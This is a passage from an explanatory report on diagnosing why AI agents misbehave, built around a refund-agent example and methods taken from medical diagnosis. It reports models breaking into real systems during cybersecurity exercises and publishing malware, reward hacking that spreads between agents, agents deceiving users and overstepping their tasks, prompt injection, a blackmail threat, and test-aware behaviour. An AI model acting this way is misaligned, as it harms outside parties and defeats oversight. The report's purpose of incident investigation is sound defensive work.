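Telling the agent what it seems to have missed gives better evidence about the cause. When Wang and colleagues added a warning naming the hazard and its consequence after each tool result, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. Most of these agents had apparently overlooked the danger, so a clearer screen or a simpler task would help them more than investigating their motives would.

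Researchers who count incidents often assume a mistake when the cause is unclear. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches public reports for signs that AI systems are deceiving people, has its classifier label uncertain cases as mundane error. This keeps doubtful cases out of the count, but a responder who followed the same rule would tend to miss the first signs that an agent is knowingly breaking rules. The paper also notes that misunderstanding will become a less plausible excuse as models improve.

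Misbehavior can spread between agents through shared notes, messages and code. An agent reads about another's breach and repeats it, so when each agent first misbehaves should depend on when it saw the bad example. Restarting one agent does little good if it reads the same notes again.

The hardest cause to rule out is a harmful aim of the model's own, because a model with such an aim might behave well until it had an opportunity to pursue it. The best sign would be harm that doesn't help with any assigned task, particularly if the agent also hides it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists concealing actions and resisting shutdown among the possible effects of misalignment. It also describes a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, and says it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow anything worse. Good evidence of this cause in live incidents is scarce, but it belongs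 on the list because missing it could be dangerous. Wrongly suspecting it can also do harm, since responders may retire a useful model and leave the actual fault in place.

| Cause | Usual onset | How widely it appears | What the trace shows | First check against the nearest rival | Right remedy | Damage from the wrong remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions, permissions or environment | At launch or after a settings change | Every run with that setting | The agent does what its settings allow | Changed model: restore the old settings but keep the model | Correct the setting; enforce limits in software | A new model meets the same trap |
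| Faulty tool or data | After a tool or data change, or under heavy load | Every agent using the tool | Sensible request, wrong result | Confusion: compare the request with what the tool did | Repair the tool or data | A prompt workaround misfires once the tool works |
| Changed model or serving software | At a release or rollout | Many unrelated tasks, sometimes only some requests | Same inputs, different behavior | Wrong setting: restore the old model but keep the settings | Roll back; tell the provider | A new prompt hides one symptom while others continue |
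| Hostile input or stolen credentials | When the agent reads the material or a thief uses the credentials | Agents with the same input; accounts the credentials open | Abrupt change of purpose, or payments without a tool call | Knowing breach: look for a matching instruction in the input | Quarantine the material, clean the memory, revoke credentials | The attacker keeps a way in |
| Confusion or lack of skill | On unusual or long tasks | Patchy, on similar cases | Misread fact or forgotten rule | Knowing breach: state the rule plainly and see if the error stops | Clearer information, simpler tasks, human approval | The shop loses a useful agent and keeps the confusing task |
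| Knowing breach of a limit | When honest work is blocked or a score is at stake | Tasks with the same obstacle | The limit, then a reason to ignore it | Harmful aim: offer an honest way to quit | Enforced limits, permission to fail, retraining | Responders close one gap and the model tries another |
| Behavior picked up from other agents | Soon after contact | Along shared records and messages | The agent sees a breach, then repeats it | Independent breach: compare agents that did and did not see it | Clean the shared record; start fresh conversations | A restarted agent picks it up again |
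| Harmful aim of the model's own | Unpredictable | Potentially any task using that model | Harm that serves no assigned task, or nothing unusual | Knowing breach: see if harm continues when it cannot help the task | Isolate every copy, keep the evidence, call the developer | The model keeps its access |

The shop's twelve identical refunds happened in separate conversations, so a setting, a tool or a model change is a more likely cause than twelve independent misunderstandings. Comparing one refund request with the resulting payment takes a minute and would confirm or rule out the simplest tool fault.

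### How causes combine

The table has one row per cause, but an incident may have several causes. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four break-ins by Claude models during capture-the-flag exercises, which are cybersecurity tests in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Over seven runs, four models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

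Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July and described them as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly called their surroundings a simulation, and Anthropic concluded they believed it. By September it had withdrawn that diagnosis, admitting it had relied too heavily on the models' accounts of their beliefs. It now blames two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps working on its task even when this could do harm.

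To test the diagnosis, Anthropic reran models from points in the recorded transcripts with some of the evidence changed. The most worrying case was Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package in a public software repository. Separate copies of the model, shown the tool results one at a time, judged 79% of these likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. In the reruns, hints that the systems were real made the model more willing to admit the possibility but did not significantly change its actions. Telling it directly that the host was on the live internet stopped the upload by the original route every time, although in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it.

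Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, acknowledged in its reasoning that the target was a real company but assumed that the exercise authorized the attack. In reruns it continued to engage with the target about 69% of the time, and more evidence that the company was real barely changed this. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. An internal research model stopped by itself after recognizing a real company's name, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. When its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, this model always quit within four turns of losing its original target.

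In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to give up. A second misconfiguration, this time in Anthropic's test software, made the quit command fail. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into an outside party's machine. Someone who looked only at the break-in would not have known that the quit command had failed.

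Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. But with more careful models, the same mistake might have led only to a near miss. Operators should close the connection first because they can do it in an afternoon, but this doesn't change the model's behavior. Even in simulated coding tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment about 60% of the time.

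These findings are limited because Anthropic was judging its own models, it relied heavily on other language models to grade the results, and many reruns began after the misconduct was under way. Still, the reruns gave different results for different models, which is hard to explain if the open connection was the only cause.

Combinations also seem common outside cybersecurity tests. *The CASE Framework* (2026) classified 62 agent incidents by the layer of the system that failed, and 51 (82%) involved at least one other layer. In one case from Shapira and colleagues, a person who didn't own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it offered to reset its email account instead. The person approved, and the reset cut off the agent's access to its mail. Adding the missing tool would have prevented that outcome, but the agent would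 still have taken destructive orders from someone who didn't own it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The best evidence that agents pick up bad behavior from one another concerns reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most using the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

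When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented copying. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated.

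Cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. Responders should therefore end the affected conversations instead of giving those agents a different task.

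To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. With one planted cheater per network and no warning to the other agents, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. These figures are weaker evidence than the planted records because most of the cheating neighbors had not been assigned to cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not become permanent.

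Early warnings reduced cheating. When one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two warnings. In a separate comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

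Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages won't apply directly to refunds. But cheating has spread similarly in a working research system. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent in a group of 100 found a way to get false proofs accepted. Accepted proofs were automatically stored in a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good technique.

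In a live incident, agents that find a bad example may already have been looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about agents that joined a message board used for misconduct, since they probably would not have found it unless they were already exploring how to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing what each agent saw. A responder can't do that after the fact, but she can check whether an agent's misconduct began before or after it read the shared material. She should also remove the bad example from the shared record, although Vaid did not test whether this stops the spread.

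### How common each cause is

Responders should usually suspect common causes first, so it would help to know how often each cause occurs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, collects 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR drew 18 of them from its own capability tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from logs.

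The collection shows that knowing breaches happen, but not how common they are compared with wrong settings or broken tools, because it includes only deliberate acts. METR chose the 18 cases from its own tests out of more than 100 successful cheating attempts because they were interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes about its models. This may mean only that Anthropic publishes more than its competitors. METR adds that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. No one can calculate a rate from the 44 cases without knowing the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

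Other collections disagree about how often an attacker is involved. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 86% of their harmful incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 184 records with real harm, of which only 87 (47%) are failures without an attacker. The two counts cover different kinds of incident, because Wang and colleagues required an agent to have acted through a tool, whereas the registry also includes attacks on AI systems and cases in which a person acted on an AI's output.

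The registry's totals also depend heavily on who reports. Of its 487 records, 285 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only five of those involved real harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved harm, but excluding the ten largest sources raises that share to 40%. Kumar and colleagues say the registry can't support estimates of failure rates.

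Ordinary software faults are common. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 documented faults from just 40 agent systems. Developers record many faults that never hurt anyone, so this number can't be compared with METR's 44 either.

An overall rate can mislead even when the total number of cases searched is known. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no break-ins as severe as the four it already knew about. But when Anthropic simulated a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, although the automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. A knowing breach could therefore be extremely rare overall and still be the most likely explanation when an agent has an impossible task. The shop would learn more from its own past faults on similar refunds, even if it has only a few dozen.

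### Comparison with the three-factor scheme

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three layers. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across uses, such as its training, system prompt and scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. System and contextual factors lead to these errors, which are the most direct cause of the harm. In a prompt injection, for example, poor filtering is a system factor and the malicious web page is a contextual one.

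This arrangement handles combinations of causes better than a list from which a responder might pick only one. It also covers the effects of training on the model, which the eight causes leave out. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practiced on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. Employees found the version trained without these exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misconduct. A responder could not have discovered this during the incident. METR says a full investigation of training causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

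The three layers don't separate some causes that a person on duty needs to tell apart. Confusion, a knowing breach and a harmful aim all count as cognitive errors. The list of decision-making errors includes both misreading the developer's intentions and prioritizing the wrong goal, although the first may need a clearer instruction and the second a locked payments tool. Ezell and colleagues had a similar problem with EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. From public information, they couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to recognize the hidden commands as malicious or had recognized them and complied anyway. Their scheme also has no separate entry for behavior learned from other agents or for the use of an agent's stolen credentials.

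Neither scheme accounts for malicious operators, who deploy an agent to do harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats them as a separate category. Both schemes also contain little about the organization behind the agent. The aviation classification that Ezell and colleagues cite as a precedent has a level for organizational influences, and Anthropic's decision to release the more usable version of Mythos 5 would belong at that level.

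## Weighing evidence the way clinicians do

An engineer who knows the possible causes still has to decide which one to believe and what to check next. Doctors have this problem with almost every patient, and since the 1970s psychologists have studied how they handle it.

### How doctors reach a diagnosis

Arthur Elstein and other early researchers asked doctors and medical students to think aloud and watched them question standardized patients (people who act out an illness). According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, doctors thought of one or a few diagnoses early in the conversation, then looked for information that would confirm or refute each one, instead of gathering all the facts first.

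An early guess is useful because it predicts what else the doctor should find. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) describes diagnosis as a guided search for those findings. In the shop's case, if someone changed the refund limit, the settings history should show it. If a customer planted instructions, the agent must have read them somewhere. An engineer with no guess would have to read all twelve traces in full.

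Medical students used the same method as experts, so the method alone doesn't make someone good at diagnosis. Experts made better guesses, and success on one case did not predict success on another. An engineer who is excellent at fixing database outages may therefore be a beginner at agent incidents, because most of the causes she thinks of are database faults.

Doctors often diagnose easy, familiar cases by recognition and reserve explicit hypothesis testing for difficult ones. According to Elstein and Schwarz, a doctor can recognize an illness by its resemblance to a particular past patient or by its fit with a general picture built up from many patients. An engineer who has seen a mistyped limit before might likewise suspect one within seconds of seeing twelve identical refunds. But few people have yet seen enough agent incidents to rely on recognition, and an incident can look like an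 ordinary software fault without being one.

### Causes that must not be missed

A dangerous cause is sometimes worth checking before a more probable one. In *What physicians reason about during admission case review*, a senior resident thought a patient's swollen ankle was most likely gout, but that septic arthritis, a joint infection, was the most important diagnosis to rule out. According to *How to think like an emergency care provider*, emergency clinicians usually memorize the worst diagnoses for each complaint, such as chest pain, and rule them out first.

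When an agent misbehaves, the causes a responder must not miss are those that would keep doing serious damage while she repaired something else. These include planted instructions and stolen credentials, because an attacker may still have a way in. They also include a harmful goal in the model itself, because other copies of the model may share it. A mistyped limit is more likely than any of these but less dangerous, since refunds are already off. The engineer can check the limit herself while someone from security looks for signs of an attacker.

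This rule should affect the order of the tests, not the engineer's estimate of what happened. Elstein and Schwarz note that doctors tend to overestimate the probability of serious but treatable diseases because they would hate to miss one. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against this double counting. "Probably a wrong setting, but we haven't excluded an attack" is a more useful note to colleagues than "probably an attack".

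The rule makes sense, but little direct evidence shows that it reduces errors. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) call it a simple and useful strategy in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, but their table of evidence lists "no published examples" for it.

### Bayes' rule and the refund case

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an opinion. Its simplest form compares two possible causes, *A* and *B*:

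odds of *A* against *B* after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if *A* is the cause than if *B* is. In symbols, it is P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*), where *E* is the evidence and the vertical bar means "given". A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help choose between the two. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1 in favor of *A*, and a ratio of 1/10 turns them into 10 to 1 in favor of *B*.

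Suppose the engineer has compared a refund request with the resulting payment and found that the agent did ask for $480, which rules out the payments tool as the cause. To keep the arithmetic short, she considers only four of the remaining causes, and **all the probabilities below are invented**. Before looking further, she assigns 50% to a wrong configuration, 25% to planted instructions, 15% to a changed model and 10% to a knowing breach of the limit. These starting estimates are called priors.

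She then opens the trace of the first excess refund. Just before the refund, the customer had pasted in text that reads like an order to the agent. She estimates an 80% chance of finding such text if planted instructions were the cause. She puts the chance at 10% if they were not, because customers sometimes paste in emails and forms with phrases like "process this in full".

To update the probabilities of all four causes, she multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that cause. This gives 0.05, 0.20, 0.015 and 0.01, which add up to 0.275. She then divides each result by 0.275 so that they sum to 100%, which raises the probability of planted instructions to 73%.

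Next she does a replay, running the agent again in isolation from a recorded state. She removes the suspicious message and leaves everything else unchanged. The agent asks for $480 again. A wrong configuration would produce this result 70% of the time, since the bad setting would still be there. Planted instructions would produce it only 5% of the time, since she has removed them.

| Cause | Prior | Chance of the suspicious text | After the text | Chance that the fault survives the replay | After the replay |
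|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong configuration | 50% | 0.10 | 18% | 0.70 | 58% |
| Planted instructions | 25% | 0.80 | 73% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Changed model | 15% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.60 | 15% |
| Knowing breach | 10% | 0.10 | 4% | 0.60 | 10% |

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why the leading diagnosis changed. The odds started at 2 to 1 in favor of a wrong configuration over planted instructions. The text was eight times as probable under planted instructions, which made the odds 1 to 4. The replay result was fourteen times as probable under a wrong configuration, which made them 3.5 to 1.

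The pasted message is the more striking evidence, but its weight depends on how often similar text appears in harmless conversations. If it appeared in 30% of them, the message would favor planted instructions by less than three to one. The message also shows only that the text came before the refund, while the replay tests whether the refund depended on the text, and apparently it did not.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 5%. If the agent had saved the customer's text to its memory, deleting the message would leave a copy behind. If the engineer thinks this likely enough to raise the 5% to 35%, planted instructions would still be the most likely cause after the replay, at 58% against 29% for a wrong configuration. She should therefore remove anything the agent saved from that conversation before she runs the replay.

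A clean replay would have changed her estimate less, because she already thought a clean result was about 80% likely. It would have raised the probability of planted instructions from 73% to 88%.

### Why the vivid clue feels stronger

Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in. If the engineer had run the replay before reading the customer's message, the probability of planted instructions would have dropped to about 2%, and the message would then have raised it to the same 17%. She would probably have been more worried, because the probability would have risen to 17% instead of falling to it. Elstein and Schwarz report that people's final opinions do depend on the order, and that they usually give more weight to later information.

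A misleading clue can also do harm at the start of a case. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students twelve written cases, some containing a vivid but misleading detail. For example, one patient with cirrhosis of the liver had once had surgery for prostate cancer, which might lead some students to diagnose a recurrence. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 when it came at the end and 0.11 when it came at the beginning. The difference between the end and the beginning was not statistically significant.

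The students who saw the detail early also spent 11% less time per word on the case, which suggests that they stopped looking for alternatives. The researchers had told them to work quickly and said that first impressions are often right, so the effect may be smaller in calmer conditions. But an engineer who is losing $960 a minute is also under pressure to work quickly.

Elstein and Schwarz describe two other errors that would favor the planted-instructions theory. People give higher probabilities to events described in more detail, and "this customer pasted in these words at 2:10" is more detailed than "some setting is wrong". People also neglect how common each cause is. If 2% of the shop's past refund faults had involved planted instructions, the same suspicious text would raise the probability of that cause to only 14%, even though the text fits it perfectly.

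*Transforming clinical reasoning* says that clinicians usually follow this logic informally instead of calculating probabilities. A responder can do the same by asking how often she would see this evidence if her favorite theory were wrong. Writing down rough numbers helps most when two people disagree, because it shows whether the disagreement is about the priors or the evidence.

She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the customer's text appears in both the chat and the customer's file because the scaffold copied it, the two copies are one clue. Ten replays with the same bad note in memory share the same flaw, so they aren't ten independent clues.

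### Choosing the next test

After the replay, the engineer still has a 42% chance of being wrong if she blames the configuration. A good next test would give different results for different causes, take little time and do no damage. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* suggests using information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to measure how well a test distinguishes between causes.

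Uncertainty about the cause, measured in bits, is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each cause and Σ sums over the causes. Two equally likely causes give one bit, and certainty gives zero. The engineer's four causes now give 1.63 bits. A test's expected information is the average amount by which its result would reduce this figure. The numbers in the next table are again invented, and the four middle columns give the chance of the result under each cause.

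| Test and result | Wrong configuration | Planted instructions | Changed model | Knowing breach | Expected information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings history shows a change to refunds that day | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38 bits | 2 minutes |
| Memory or the other eleven conversations contain similar planted text | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.31 bits | 10 minutes |
| Fault disappears in several replays with the previous model | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.27 bits | 40 minutes |
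| Agent says that it thought the refund was allowed | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 bits | 1 minute |

Reading the settings history is the best check for the engineer to do herself. Finding a change would raise the probability of a wrong configuration to 92%, while finding none would lower it to 24%, making it less likely than either planted instructions or a changed model. Asking the agent is quicker but almost useless, because it might give the same answer under any of the four causes.

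The score in bits treats every cause as equally important, which is a mistake when one of them is dangerous. The search for planted text scores slightly lower than the settings history, but finding nothing would cut the probability of planted instructions from 17% to about 2%, roughly the shop's stop threshold. A second person should start this search at once. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* similarly proposes that a disease's severity help decide which tests a patient gets first.

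Some informative tests are too risky. The engineer could switch refunds back on for a minute and watch, but this could cost another $960 and would put the shop back in danger if an attacker were involved. A replay is safe only if the copy of the agent can't reach the real payments system.

### How diagnoses go wrong

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon examined 100 diagnostic errors in hospitals. Ninety had injured patients, including 33 who died. The researchers reviewed the records and, where possible, interviewed the people involved. Seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, they found 548 contributing factors, or almost six per case.

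Organizational faults, such as poor procedures, teamwork or communication, contributed to 65% of the cases. Faults in thinking contributed to 74%, so many cases had both. The most common single cause was premature closure, which means no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. In the refund case, the engineer would make this error if she found the customer's message, reported an attack and never ran the replay. The shop might then block the customer and turn refunds back on with the wrong limit still in place.

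These figures don't show how dangerous it is to stop early, because the study included only errors and left out doctors who stopped just as early and were right. The cases also came from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, which don't give a typical sample.

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* avoids part of this problem by starting with admissions instead of known errors. Two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 randomly ordered patients from five Swiss hospitals and found errors in 52 cases (15%). In 40 of the 52, one contributing factor was that nobody had considered the correct diagnosis.

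Bayes' rule can't correct that kind of mistake. If the true cause is missing from the engineer's table, the probabilities of the four causes in it will still add up to 100%, and one of them will look like the answer. One warning sign is evidence that would be surprising whichever of the four were true. For example, if the agent paid exactly $480 in every replay, whatever the model, settings or messages, she should look for a cause outside the table, such as a wrong amount in the order records.

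### Training against bias, or more knowledge?

If faulty thinking contributes to three-quarters of errors, it seems natural to train people to think better. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry made an influential case for this training in *The importance of cognitive errors in diagnosis and strategies to minimize them* (2003). The paper argued that models of decision-making had paid too little attention to biases, and that people had been too pessimistic about reducing them.

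*Cognitive debiasing 1* (2013), a later paper by Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, explains how the training should help. The doctor deliberately breaks from intuition and then checks the first impression analytically. The paper adds that fatigue, lack of sleep and mental overload make bias more likely. All three are common among engineers on call.

In their second paper, Croskerry and colleagues list dozens of techniques and acknowledge that the evidence for them is mixed. Reflecting on a first diagnosis improved accuracy in difficult cases, but asking people to consider the opposite view reduced one bias only marginally. They also mention emergency physicians who don't read the nurse's notes until they have examined the patient, so that someone else's theory won't influence them. Nobody has published a test of this practice, but the shop could copy it with almost no effort. The engineer could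 ask a colleague to read a trace without telling him about the suspicious message.

The medical education researcher Geoffrey Norman and colleagues reply that knowledge matters more than awareness of bias. They argue that a doctor who misses a disease usually doesn't know enough about how it differs from similar ones, and that slowing down won't supply that knowledge. Al Essa and colleagues agree, and say their group's earlier experiments found no effect of bias among doctors who knew which findings distinguish the look-alike diseases. Mamede co-wrote both Al Essa's paper and Croskerry's, so the two camps overlap.

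Graber's study seems to contradict Norman, because it attributed only about 3% of errors to gaps in knowledge, according to *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*. But reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may find bias too easily. Laura Zwaan and others gave experts written cases that fitted two diagnoses equally well. The experts hardly agreed on which biases the doctor had shown, and they identified twice as many when the doctor turned out to be wrong, although the reasoning was the same. People who review an agent incident after learning its cause could easily overestimate the responder's bias in the same way.

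Recent reviews disagree about debiasing training. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, says that the evidence is mixed but tends to show a benefit across various measures. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that bias and missing knowledge contribute comparably to errors, and that training aimed only at bias has given inconsistent results. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure, since a student can learn to name a bias without making better diagnoses.

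Norman's side has the stronger case on what to do. In one trial with doctors, a checklist of general questions about biased thinking gave no significant benefit, but a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy. For incident responders, this favors a list of possible causes, with the signs that distinguish them, over a poster about premature closure. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* suggests that checklists of possible diagnoses and explicit probabilities may also help with confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. Simulated incidents could give responders practice in telling causes apart.

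### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Without medicine's long records of past cases, the engineer has to guess her priors, and the published collections of agent incidents differ too much to help. If she had started with 50% for planted instructions and 25% for a wrong configuration, the same two pieces of evidence would have left planted instructions slightly ahead, at 38% against 33%. When reasonable priors give different answers, another test will help her more than refining the calculation.

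Medicine has a partial advantage here. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says neither autopsies nor malpractice cases fully account for diagnostic errors. Typical estimates put the error rate at 10% to 15%, with about 5% in radiology and 12% in emergency medicine.

Likelihood ratios are even harder to find. Medical researchers calculate them by giving a test to many patients whose diagnosis they can confirm by other means, such as a biopsy. Few agent incidents get a confirmed diagnosis. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own models, withdrew its first explanation of the break-ins by Claude within two months. A team could estimate some ratios by putting known faults into an isolated copy of its agent and counting how often each test detects them. It would have to repeat the work after a major model update, because the new model might respond differently.

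The calculation also assumes that there is exactly one cause. Patients can have several illnesses at once, but doctors know many of the usual combinations. In the refund case, someone might have accidentally disabled the payment check, and a customer might then have exploited that with planted text. The engineer could add a row for each pair of causes, but four causes make six pairs, and she would have to guess a likelihood for each. It is more practical to repair the leading cause in the isolated copy and rerun the replay with the customer's message put back. If the fault returns, she needs to look for another cause.

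Finally, an agent may behave differently because someone is testing it. Medicine has a mild version of this problem, since some people's blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it. A model might detect that the payments system in a replay is a copy and keep to the limit for that reason. Suppose this halves the chance that a knowing breach shows up in the replay, from 0.6 to 0.3. A clean replay would then have a probability of 0.7 if the breach was knowing and 0.3 if the configuration was wrong. It should therefore more than double the engineer's odds of a knowing breach against a wrong configuration, though she might take it as a sign that she can trust the model.

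## What must be recorded

The engineer's best next check is to read the settings history, but she can do that only if the shop has kept one. Most of her other checks also depend on records that somebody decided to keep before the incident. A good way to choose these records is to list the questions a responder will ask and identify the record needed to answer each. Ezell and colleagues similarly link each type of information to the causes it can reveal. The list below draws on theirs, with separate entries for approvals, memory changes and messages between agents.

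| Question | Record that answers it | What stays unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered, and with what settings? | Exact model version, temperature and other settings, scaffold version | Whether the model changed or only its instructions did |
| What had the operator told it? | Full text of the instructions and tool definitions, as sent | Whether the agent broke a limit or followed a wrong one |
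| What else had it read? | Messages, web pages and retrieved documents, in the words the model received | Whether someone planted instructions |
| What did it do, and what came back? | Each tool call with its arguments, result and any error | Whether the agent or the tool chose $480 |
| What had it saved earlier? | Each memory change, with the old text, the new text, the time and the run | Whether a bad note came from another conversation |
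| Whose access did it use? | The account and credential identifier for each call, and how the agent got them | Whether a thief made the payment |
| Who allowed it? | Each approval, with the person, the time and the exact action they saw | Whether a manager agreed or the agent only claimed so |
| Which other agents influenced it? | Messages and shared notes, with the sender and the time of reading | Whether the behavior spread or began independently |
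| What reasons did it give? | Chain of thought, where the provider supplies it | Which explanations to test first |

Every entry also needs a time and an identifier for the run, so the engineer can match entries from different systems. The records should hold the text itself, because a link to "the current refund policy" no longer shows the original wording once somebody edits the policy. Ezell and colleagues would also keep the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. If an order record wrongly showed a price of $480 at 2:10 and a colleague corrected it at 3:00, only a saved copy would reveal the mistake.

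### One refund through a trace

Engineers usually store a trace as a set of nested spans, each of which records one operation and its start and end times. For the shop's first excess refund, an outer span covers the agent's whole run, and the spans inside it each cover one model call or tool call.

At 2:10 the scaffold assembles the text for the model. The span for that model call should hold the full text and keep the shop's instructions separate from the customer's words. The model replies with a tool call for $480, which gets an identifier. The next span carries the same identifier and holds the arguments that the payments tool received, the account it used and the result. The engineer can match the two spans to confirm that the tool received the arguments that the model sent. The result then appears in the input to the next model call, and the agent tells the customer that the money is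 on its way.

The next table shows how that trace might look under two of the possible causes. The entries are invented.

| Field | Planted instructions | Configuration error |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit in the instructions | $100 | $1,000 |
| Last change to the instructions | Three weeks earlier | 1:40 that afternoon |
| Customer's message | A complaint, plus text ordering a $480 refund | An ordinary complaint |
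| Amount requested | $480 | $480 |
| Account used | The agent's usual account | The agent's usual account |
| Approval | None, though the limit required one | None, because the limit in force did not require one |
| Result | Paid | Paid |

The amount, the account and the result are the same in both columns, and those are the fields an ordinary payments log keeps. An engineer can use that log to prove that the shop lost money, but it won't help her explain why. The two causes differ in what the model read. If she found both a $1,000 limit and a suspicious message, she couldn't tell from the trace alone which one mattered, and she would still need the replay.

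Ezell and colleagues want much the same records for EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw: the malicious email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and the change log for Microsoft's defenses.

### What OpenTelemetry covers and leaves out

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software teams common formats for telemetry. Its conventions for generative AI set common field names, so an engineer can search traces from different vendors' products in the same way. The conventions are unfinished. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and the project has moved the work to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*.

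OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists much of what a responder needs, including the instructions, the messages to and from the model, the temperature, and the arguments and results of tool calls. It also has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that generated the response. In its example, the first is "gpt-4" and the second is "gpt-4-0613". A provider can point the general name at a new version without the team running the agent changing anything, so the second field is the one to check when responders suspect that the model has changed. Neither field would reveal a fault in the serving software.

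Standard tools leave much of the useful content unrecorded by default. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, notes that teams must explicitly turn on the recording of prompts and replies. A team that keeps the default settings may therefore know how long each refund conversation took and how many tokens it used, but not what the model read.

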